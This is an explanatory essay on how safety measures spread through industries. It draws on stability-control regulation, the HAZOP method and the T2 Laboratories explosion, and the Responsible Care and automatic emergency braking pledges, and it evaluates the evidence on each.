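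But a manufacturer might still pass without ESC, for example by tuning the tyres and suspension for this one manoeuvre. The car could then spin on a wet bend that the test did not cover. NHTSA's 2007 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, states that devising a single test that only ESC could pass would be "almost impossible". The agency also had no practical, repeatable test for cars that plough straight on instead of turning, and expected developing one to take several years.

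NHTSA had no test for ploughing, in which a car turns less than the driver steers. It considered delaying the rule or leaving ploughing out until it had one, but rejected both options on safety grounds. Instead, it required a system that can brake each wheel separately, monitor steering and yaw rate, and adjust engine power. Inspectors can check that the hardware and software are present, and the driving test shows whether they prevent a spin. A driver may switch ESC off, for instance to free a car from sand, but it must come back on the next time the car starts.

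Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that NHTSA was counting the benefits of sophisticated systems while requiring simpler ones. NHTSA disagreed, but it added engine control to the final definition so that manufacturers could not drop it. The rule still relies on some trust in manufacturers because it has no test for ploughing. NHTSA could only argue that they were unlikely to weaken a function their systems already had.

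### The same carmakers in countries without a rule

The European Union required ESC on new types of vehicle from November 2011 and on all newly registered vehicles from November 2014. According to Bosch, 82% of new cars worldwide had ESC by 2020, up from 64% in 2016. The remaining 18% included cars from companies that already fitted it elsewhere.

Global NCAP, a British charity's programme that crash-tests cars and campaigns for stronger rules, noted in *Trio Of Three Stars But Shocking Zero For The Nissan ‘Hardbody’* that Hyundai sold the i20 in South Africa without the ESC that was standard in Europe. Sowetan's *‘Safety of our customers is our top priority’* (2018) reported that most manufacturers left ESC off their cheaper cars there, and pointed to minimal legal requirements and low demand from buyers. In the adoption condition, qF (the expected penalty) and S were close to zero.

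In 2020 Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan Hardbody pickup, sold in Africa without ESC, into a second-hand 2015 Nissan Navara, built for Europe with ESC. The comparison overstates how much the difference between the pickups reflects a decision about ESC alone, because the Hardbody was a 1997 design that Nissan had stopped selling in Europe more than ten years before the test, as Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety ‘double standard‘* points out.

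A head-on crash test in June 2022 compared Hyundai's cheapest sedans in Mexico and the United States. The American Accent had ESC and six airbags. The Mexican Grand i10 had two airbags and no ESC, according to Mexico Business News' *NCAP Warns of Double Standards Regarding Safety*. Hyundai built the Accent in Mexico for American buyers and imported the i10 from India for Mexican ones, so a lack of manufacturing skill in Mexico cannot explain the gap. The cars were different models, and the test did not measure the effect of ESC, which acts before a crash, so the relevant evidence here is the difference in equipment.

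Price and local incomes surely played a part, but so did politics. David Ward, who led the charity behind Global NCAP, blamed "relentless lobbying" by Mexico's carmakers' association for delays to rules on ESC and crash protection. Ward was campaigning for those rules and gave no details of the lobbying.

Fiat's South American cars suggest that the gap can close. Motor1's *Fiat Argo, Cronos Earn Dismal Zero-Star Crash Rating From Latin NCAP* reported that Latin NCAP, which rates cars in Latin America and the Caribbean, gave both models zero stars in a test where neither had ESC as standard. In December 2026 the Brazilian-built Fiat Fastback had standard ESC but still got zero stars, partly because it lacked side head protection for rear passengers, according to Padeanu's *Stellantis Bombs Crash Test As Fiat Fastback Gets Zero Stars*. Bosch lists Brazil among the countries with a legal requirement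 or an industry commitment to fit ESC. Manufacturers there can evidently fit one expected safety system while leaving out others.

Companies can also limit how much buyers learn from ratings. Latin NCAP's *Zero rating for Sportage, New Accent and Wingle 5* reports that the programme tested a Sportage without standard ESC and then invited Kia to submit a better-equipped one, but Kia declined. The programme's new rules, which run until 2029, include the elk test, according to Parabrisas' *Latin NCAP actualizó su protocolo de seguridad* (2026).

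## HAZOP, a chemical company's method for finding hazards

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way of holding a meeting, so it is harder to hand over than electronic stability control, which a carmaker can buy as a finished part. A team goes through the drawings of a chemical plant section by section and asks what would happen if that section did not behave as designed. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British company, developed the method in the 1960s. It spread through the chemical industry, but it had not reached T2 Laboratories, a small Florida manufacturer, when the company's reactor exploded in 2007.

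### One pipe, worked through

Suppose a reactor makes a fuel additive in a reaction that gives off heat. A pipe like the one at T2 carries city water through a control valve into a jacket around the reactor, where the water boils and removes the heat.

The team first writes down the purpose of the pipe, which is to deliver enough water to keep the reaction at its intended temperature. It then combines a parameter, such as flow, with a series of guide words. Each combination describes a departure from the design. For each departure, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences, notes existing safeguards and decides whether anyone needs to act.

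| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Supply valve fails closed, or debris blocks the pipe | Reaction heats up out of control and may burst the reactor | Operator opens a bypass valve by hand | Install a second water supply; test how the reaction behaves without cooling |
| Less flow | Valve sticks partly closed | Temperature climbs slowly | Temperature reading | Add a flow meter with an alarm |
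| More flow | Valve fails open | Reaction stalls, and unreacted chemicals build up | Temperature reading | Write a procedure for restarting safely |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the city main drops | Water drains out of the jacket | None | Fit a valve that allows flow in one direction only |
| Something as well as water | Minerals in the supply | Scale coats the jacket and slows cooling | None | Inspect and clean the jacket |

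The causes of "no" and "less" flow, and the mineral scale, come from *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board. The other entries are illustrative.

The team then does the same for temperature, pressure and other parameters before moving to the next pipe. With seven guide words and six parameters, each section has 42 combinations, and a plant with 100 sections has 4,200. Many are meaningless, but Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that teams used to work through them anyway. Later guidance was to choose the realistic combinations beforehand.

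Guide words make a team consider events that none of its members has seen, such as water flowing backwards, but somebody still has to think of the cause. Crawley describes a water tank on an offshore platform that collapsed because a little rainwater had sealed its vent pipe. The investigators worked this out by running a HAZOP after the accident, but he thinks one beforehand would probably have missed it.

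### Why ICI developed the method and shared it

ICI was building much larger plants in the 1960s, and some of them worked badly. One xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up.

ICI already used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that three people met three days a week for four months. In those roughly 150 days of staff time, they found many hazards and operating problems that ICI would otherwise have missed. Crawley dates this study to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968.

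The "operability" in HAZOP's name matters for adoption because a study that prevents a three-year delay in reaching full production can be worth 150 days of work even if it prevents no injuries. This makes A in the adoption condition (the losses the company itself avoids) large, so HAZOP could appeal to a company that cared little about safety.

Trevor Kletz, ICI's technical safety adviser, did much to make HAZOP known, though he called himself its advocate, not its inventor. In 1968 he started a safety newsletter with about 30 readers. By 1982 it went to several thousand people, including staff of other companies, universities and regulators. The Institution of Chemical Engineers, a British professional body, offered the first HAZOP course outside ICI in 1974, with ICI tutors. In 1977 the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, issued what Crawley calls the first formulation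 of the method. It drew on the work of H. G. Lawley and other ICI engineers.

None of these histories mentions a patent, a licence fee, or a decision by ICI's board to give the method away. Kletz did not ask permission to start his newsletter. He reckoned that a request would be refused half the time, but that if he went ahead without asking, nobody would object 19 times out of 20. Sharing probably did little harm to ICI's business, since customers did not choose a chemical supplier by how it reviewed its drawings. It may also have helped ICI, because an accident at a competitor could bring stricter rules for everyone.

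*ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* says that ICI's response to the Flixborough disaster made Kletz a global leader in the field and earned the whole group recognition for its skills.

ICI's safety record also improved. In 1968 it had seven deaths per 100 million working hours, four of them from process risks such as fires and leaks. By 1982 the rate was 2.5, with almost none from process risks. The rate from other causes fell only from about 3 to 2.5, so nearly all the improvement came in the kind of accident that HAZOP addresses. But Kletz was also changing plant design and how staff learned from past accidents, among other things, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to HAZOP.

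### What Flixborough and Bhopal changed

On 1 June 1974 an explosion killed 28 people at Nypro's plant in Flixborough, England, which made caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon. The first outside HAZOP course ran soon afterwards and was full. This fits Kletz's recollection that most plant designers had been confident they could control hazards until Flixborough and Bhopal, though one full course is weak evidence of demand across an industry.

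A disaster at one company changes its competitors' estimate of A, which may have been far too low, and makes a new law more likely, even though it does not make their plants more dangerous.

In 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, killing more than 2,000 people according to OSHA (1992). Kletz had argued in a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", that companies should keep smaller stocks of dangerous chemicals. He doubted that the people responsible at Union Carbide had ever heard of the idea. His advice had been public for six years, but Union Carbide apparently adopted it only after the disaster, when it and other companies greatly reduced their stocks of methyl isocyanate and similar chemicals.

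Bhopal also led to Responsible Care, an industry pledge, and to new American law. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigated American producers and users of methyl isocyanate. It found that its own standards dealt mainly with routine exposure to chemicals and did not specifically cover process hazards. It issued its new rule in February 1992, more than seven years after the disaster.

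### Skills that a manual does not teach

The guide words fit on a card, but using them well takes tacit knowledge. Crawley explains that the study leader, now called the facilitator, should challenge the team without supplying answers, even after seeing the same fault at another plant, because supplying them can demotivate the others. A good facilitator notices when someone shakes their head slightly or says "errr", and draws that person into the discussion. Teams can tire within five minutes, and the facilitator then has to stop, even halfway through a section.

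In the 1980s many HAZOP leaders had only a few days' exposure to the method. They read out combinations of words in a staccato way, and a secretary without technical training sometimes took the notes. In 2000 the Institution of Chemical Engineers published a fuller guide that defined the roles of leader, recorder and team member. In 2008 it added a sample dialogue to show how a facilitator and a team interact, and it now runs courses for facilitators and team members.

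In the United States, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, has done similar work. Its member companies write guidelines on preventing large chemical releases. In 1992 it began supplying teaching materials to universities, and in 2004 it set up a group to help companies with limited technical expertise manage reactive chemicals. One of its reference books on the subject is free online. But in a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, which the CSB cites, only 11% required students to study process safety, and another 13% offered it as an elective.

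Consultants are a third route. They can bring experience from one plant to the next, as suppliers did with stability control, but the client has to act on their advice.

### The US rule and the international standard

OSHA's 1992 rule, called Process Safety Management, made hazard analysis compulsory at plants that hold certain toxic chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas in one place. Employers must compile written information about the process before they begin the analysis, and must consult employees about the analysis. They must also write operating procedures, train operators and review changes to the process.

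The rule lets employers choose from six named methods, including HAZOP and simple checklists, or use an appropriate equivalent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended the approach to protecting neighbouring communities. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the EPA based the strictest tier of its 1996 regulations on OSHA's rule. J. J. Keller's *68.67 Process hazard analysis* reproduces the same list of methods and shows that the EPA accepts analyses done for OSHA. In the adoption condition, the two rules added an expected penalty (qF) for having no analysis, but a company could avoid the penalty by using a cheaper method than HAZOP.

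The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, published a standard in 2001 to make HAZOP studies more consistent. IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, defines a set of guide words and explains how to prepare, run and document a study. The 2016 edition clarified the terminology and includes examples from a broad range of applications. The standard gives buyers, consultants and regulators a common description of a proper HAZOP, but following it is voluntary unless one of them requires it.

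### T2 Laboratories

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 in Jacksonville, Florida, in 1996. It had 12 employees in 2007, and its main product was a petrol additive called MCMT. On 19 December 2007, while T2 was making its 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, including 28 members of the public at nearby businesses.

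The only credible cause the CSB found was insufficient cooling. T2 had no backup water supply that the operator could turn on quickly, and it ran parts of the cooling system until they failed. The chemist had tested the reaction in a one-litre vessel at up to 380°F, but above 390°F a second, much more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. The reactor had a disk that would burst to release pressure, but T2 had set it to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. At that pressure, no disk of any size could have saved the reactor, whereas a setting of 75 would probably have prevented the explosion.

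One of T2's design consultants identified the need for a HAZOP while the company was scaling up from the laboratory, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The fire destroyed some of the company's records, but T2's behaviour also suggests that it did not analyse the hazards properly. When three of its first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, it adjusted the recipe and carried on. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger, and there is no record of further analysis.

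A study as long as ICI's first would have occupied all 12 employees for more than 12 days, although T2's single process should have needed far less. Cost may have played a part, but the CSB's explanation was that T2 did not recognise the danger. Neither owner had worked with reactive chemicals before, and one of them went to the control room to help with the cooling problem that killed him. Owners who understood the risk would be unlikely to have run the plant this way, so their estimate of A in the adoption condition was badly wrong.

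The CSB thinks a thorough HAZOP would probably have shown the need to test the reaction at higher temperatures and to examine the limits of the cooling and pressure relief systems. A team that knew no more than the owners might have done a less thorough one, writing "temperature rises" beside "no flow", listing the operator as a safeguard and moving on.

The law did not require T2 to do any such study. T2 used none of the toxic chemicals on OSHA's list, and when OSHA tested the mixture from the step that exploded, the mixture did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid. The EPA's programme did not cover the process either. Both rules apply to listed chemicals and categories of chemicals, but the danger at T2 came from how its chemicals reacted together.

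The gap was already well known. In 2002 the CSB counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001. They killed 108 people, and more than half of the accidents involved chemicals that neither rule covered. The board asked both agencies to extend their rules, but neither had fully done so by 2009. In 2019 an explosion killed four people at AB Specialty Silicones in Illinois, and the CSB found that neither rule covered the chemicals involved.

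In 2024 a runaway reaction at Givaudan's food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two employees. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), the CSB's report on the explosion identifies two earlier recommendations to the agencies that might have helped prevent it. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026) reports that the board has again asked OSHA to cover reactive hazards better. Bhopal led to a federal rule, but a known gap in that rule remains even after three smaller American explosions killed ten workers.

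### Studies done to satisfy a requirement

A company can also carry out a HAZOP and then ignore the results, adopting the method only on paper. Crawley writes that some people treat the study as a "necessary evil" and overlook the actions it calls for. After an accident at Kuraray America, a chemical manufacturer, the CSB's *Kuraray America Inc Final Report* (2022) listed the safeguards and recommendations in hazard analyses among the safety issues.

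This evidence consists of one expert's experience and individual accidents, so it does not show how common poor studies are or that the law causes them. In the 1980s, before the American rule existed, Crawley had already noticed people leaving studies unfinished and not writing up the results. A legal requirement probably increases the number of both good and bad studies, because an inspector can check that a report exists much more easily than whether the team thought hard.

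The findings of a good study may also stay with the company that paid for it. In 1984, a HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform in the North Sea found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that removes gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. Crawley writes that the Deepwater Horizon rig had an off-the-shelf version of the device, whose seal blew during the 2010 disaster and released gas into the drilling area. He believes the changes made on Clyde could have reduced the damage.

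### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The EPA strengthened its programme in 2024, but on 12 March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering the changes. On 24 February 2026 it proposed to weaken or withdraw many of them. *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026) lists third-party audits, employee participation and the analysis of safer technologies among the requirements affected. The EPA estimates that companies would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The EPA argues that some requirements duplicate OSHA's and that there are no specific data showing that others reduce accidents.

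The proposal would bring the programme closer to OSHA's rule. That rule also requires a hazard analysis, so companies it covers would still have to do one, but with fewer outside checks on its quality. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). Without a new rule, several of the 2024 obligations will begin in May 2027.

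OSHA is unlikely to close the gap for reactive chemicals soon. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists the update of OSHA's process safety rule as a long-term action, which means the agency expects to do nothing new on it within 12 months.

The Trump administration has also asked Congress to abolish the CSB, as Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*. The spill happened on 26 May 2026, when a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. The board was still operating in October, but it can only recommend changes and cannot fine anyone. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Ohio had a fatal explosion in 2021, has not answered the board's letters. The CSB sent one of them after the company pleaded guilty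 to a federal crime over the explosion.

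## Two industry pledges, Responsible Care and automatic emergency braking

Chemical companies also responded to Bhopal with a public pledge, Responsible Care, to keep improving their safety and environmental record. In 2016, 20 carmakers made a much narrower pledge, to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all their new American cars. AEB applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Neither pledge included fines for companies that broke it. All 20 carmakers met their main target by 2023, but the published studies show no sign that Responsible Care made its members cut pollution faster than other companies.

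### A reputation that competitors share

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore face higher insurance costs or stricter regulation because of a careless competitor's accident.

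In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King looked for this effect in share prices. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured people, excluding Bhopal. For the five days after each accident, they compared the share prices of companies with chemical operations to the prices expected without the accident. A company that had an average accident, with three or four employees injured, lost about 1.4% of its market value, and a further 2.6% if an employee died.

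Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3% after an average accident before Bhopal, and about 1.1% in the five years after it. Once Responsible Care began, their loss was negligible. The time since the disaster did not help explain the losses, which suggests that fading memories of Bhopal were not why the losses shrank.

The improvement came because accidents at member companies now did less damage to other companies' shares. Barnett and King think members' openness with the public made their accidents less alarming. But members' shares were no better protected than those of companies that had not joined the programme.

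Enjoying a benefit that others pay for is called free riding. Suppose that one company's improvement would cost it c and be worth B to the whole industry, and that the company receives a share s of that benefit. If it looks only at its own accounts, it makes the improvement when

sB > c

If c is $10 million and B is $40 million, a company that receives 30% of the benefit gains $12 million and goes ahead. A company that receives 2% gains only $0.8 million and declines, but it still receives 2% of the benefit when the larger company acts. King and Lenox cite Du Pont as a company with so much at stake that joining makes sense whatever others do. In their data, larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members.

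Companies whose plants were dirtier than others of the same size and type were also more likely to join Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists two problems besides free riding: adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which companies join and then make less effort because membership protects them.

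### What the chemical companies promised

Canadian chemical makers started Responsible Care in 1985. The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, followed in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The programme has ten guiding principles and originally had six codes, which covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale.

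The codes contained more than 100 practices but did not specify the results a company should achieve. Members had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each company chose how much to reduce them. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

The American association made the programme a condition of membership. Had it been optional, companies with poor records could have kept the association's services while leaving the cost of reform to others. The condition did not apply to companies outside the association, and Nash, who has studied these codes, notes that they still enjoy many of the benefits of its lobbying. In King and Lenox's sample of about 1,500 companies, only 130 were members in 1990, although they owned about a third of the plants. In many other countries, according to *Voluntary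 Codes*, chemical associations did not require their members to take part.

Members assessed their own progress, and each year the company's chief executive signed a report on it and sent it to the association. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The American nuclear industry's institute, by contrast, could turn to a regulator. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

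Outsiders had trouble checking what members did. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

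### Pollution at members' plants

American factories must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government, which publishes the figures. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with non-members.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and calculated

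relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant that emits more than comparable plants has a positive score, and a fall in the score from one year to the next counts as improvement. King and Lenox put the scores on a common scale and averaged them for each company.

On this scale, members improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members, with a standard error of 0.014. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but it is small compared with the typical variation in yearly changes, which was about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

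Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most with companies that had not joined, by drawing attention to them. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were cutting pollution, but no faster than before the pledge.

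Members may have improved slowly because companies with difficult plants were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their method relies on the fact that when a company joins, all its plants become members. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical joining because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership itself.

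They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year on average, so the increase would cancel about four years of progress. But the earlier version, with fewer plants, found no average change in pollution per employee and found increases of 7–9% only in some analyses. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. The 15.9% estimate is therefore uncertain, but neither version found the reduction that members had promised.

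Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the data behind King and Lenox's results, which relied partly on plants' own reports of how their output had changed. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists found a much more favourable effect on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. They counted accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

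Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The researchers claim that members would have had even more accidents without the programme. To estimate how many more, they used a rule that forced some companies to cut certain air pollutants. These companies could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, since they had to reduce pollution anyway, but the equipment that cleans their exhaust air is unlikely to prevent explosions or falls.

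The size of the effect is doubtful. When the researchers simply matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

The 69% estimate also conflicts with another of their results. They separately studied 212 of the 304 accidents, those that involved chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the codes. They estimated that without the programme, members' plants would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. Both figures can't be right, because the first covers only some of the accidents counted in the second. Both methods show a reduction, so the programme probably prevented some accidents, but it would be unwise to rely on the 69% figure.

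Any benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that other chemical companies caught up.

### Who pays for accidents and pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results to how much each kind of improvement benefits the company. Preventing accidents reduces the company's liability and insurance costs, so A in the adoption condition (the losses the company itself avoids) is large. Cutting pollution often brings it no profit, because the law did not limit several of the chemicals and much of the harm falls on other people. Preventing accidents can also cost less, since managers can prevent some by paying more attention to safety, whereas cutting pollution usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process.

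The share prices support the first part of this explanation, since the company that had the accident lost more value than its competitors did. But if preventing accidents is profitable, non-members should have the same reason to do it, even without a pledge. Self-interest alone therefore can't explain why members did better.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's answer is that the programme directed senior managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual report, and those from leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. This is plausible if companies underestimate their own losses, as the owners of T2 Laboratories did, because a pledge can correct a bad estimate of A. With pollution, however, managers might estimate the company's losses correctly and still find that cleaning up costs more than it saves.

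The evidence is inconclusive. Fatal accidents, which cost a company the most in the share-price study, did not fall significantly, although there were only about 100 to analyse. Explosions also harm neighbours, and pollution can harm a company's own workers, so neither harm is purely internal or external. The lower cost of preventing accidents could explain the results by itself, regardless of who is harmed. Nobody has separated the two explanations by, for example, comparing cheap and expensive ways of cutting the same pollution.

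### Outside certification after 2005

In 2002 the American association decided to require certification by independent auditors. Members had to start in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

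*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside Responsible Care between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

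One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a plant can have a plan, carry it out and review it every year without emitting any less. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that members were already following the safety requirements out of self-interest, so the audits could add little.

Membership may also have reduced pressure from regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. If inspectors treat membership as a sign of good performance when it is not, a pledge reduces qF, the expected penalty, for the companies that most need that deterrent.

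### A pledge that outsiders could count

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not do enough. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group backed by insurers, challenged carmakers to make AEB standard. Ten agreed that month and another ten by March 2016, according to NHTSA. Together they sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States.

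The terms that IIHS (2016) published were far more specific than those of Responsible Care.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Braking pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 | 20 |
| Promise | Continuous improvement | AEB on nearly all light vehicles, later counted as 95% |
| Deadline | None | Production year from September 2022 to August 2023 |
| Progress reports | Self-assessments sent to the trade association | Each carmaker's share, published every year |
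| Penalty | Expulsion, which the association had not used | None |

The main deadline applied to vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded. Carmakers had until the production year starting in September 2024 to include cars with manual gearboxes, and another year to include heavier vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. To count, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. It also had to warn the driver in time.

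Carmakers supplied their own figures, as chemical companies did, but checking whether a new car has AEB is much easier than checking whether a chemical plant is improving continuously. Consumer Reports, which tests cars for its readers, helped monitor the results.

### Who finished early and who lagged

Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes had met the target by August 2019, according to NHTSA. A year later ten carmakers had met it, but five others were still fitting AEB to less than half of their vehicles, as IIHS reported in *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020).

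The table shows the eight carmakers below 95% in the year to August 2021. The figures come from IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

| Carmaker | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Mitsubishi | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Kia | 89% | 94% | 100% |
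| Maserati | 72% | 71% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 59% | 70% | 96% |
| General Motors | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Stellantis | 43% | 96% | 96% |

Three of the slowest carmakers, Maserati, Jaguar Land Rover and Porsche, sell expensive cars. Their customers could surely have afforded AEB, which Hyundai and Mazda were already fitting to nearly all their vehicles. The three companies may have been waiting to redesign particular models, or may have thought their buyers cared more about other things.

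Five carmakers first met the target in the final year. Kia was already close, but the other four made large gains that year, including Maserati, which had made none the year before. This suggests the deadline mattered. Carmakers planned to put stability control in only 71% of new vehicles in the last year before the law required it in all of them. The braking pledge brought even the slowest carmaker to 96% without a legal requirement.

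The AEB pledge was less effective for heavy pickups and vans. The 2016 announcement promised AEB on "virtually all" trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. By 2023, IIHS was describing this target as 95% of a carmaker's entire production, including the heavier vehicles. General Motors already met that target, even though it fitted AEB to only 6% of its heavier vehicles, because it made so many lighter ones. Ford fitted AEB to 78% of its heavier vehicles, Stellantis to 47%, and Mercedes and Nissan to all of theirs.

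### What the pledge did for crashes

IIHS found that systems combining a warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half. In 2016 it had estimated a 40% reduction for systems that met the pledge. It expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but these figures are projections from the crash studies, and nobody has counted the crashes that the pledge itself prevented.

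Measuring the effect of the automatic emergency braking (AEB) pledge requires knowing how many cars would have had AEB without it. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make AEB standard three years earlier than a regulation could. That estimate is hard to check because almost the whole industry signed, leaving few non-signers for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because many chemical companies stayed out, so they could compare members with non-members.

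Carmakers had other reasons to fit AEB. NHTSA planned to include it in its star ratings from the 2018 model year, IIHS considered it when giving safety awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars that had it as standard. All three raised S, the profit from being safer. Insurers hoped to find out whether they could offer discounts. Buyers also get much of the benefit of AEB themselves, since it prevents damage to their own cars.

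The success of the braking pledge is therefore weak evidence that a measurable promise would have made chemical companies cut pollution. But it shows that an industry can sometimes keep a promise without formal penalties. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, and suggested that informed outsiders could help by publishing each company's performance, which is roughly what IIHS and Consumer Reports did for AEB.

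### The critics' case

Critics argue that the pledge required too little. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph still hits the vehicle in front, although the slowdown is useful. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the car keeps (15/25)², or 36%, of its original energy. The pledge also required no braking test above 25 mph.

The pledge also did not require cars to brake for pedestrians, who bear the external harm from crashes. Many carmakers added pedestrian detection anyway, partly because IIHS required it for its awards. But IIHS reported in 2022 that most of these systems did not work well in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

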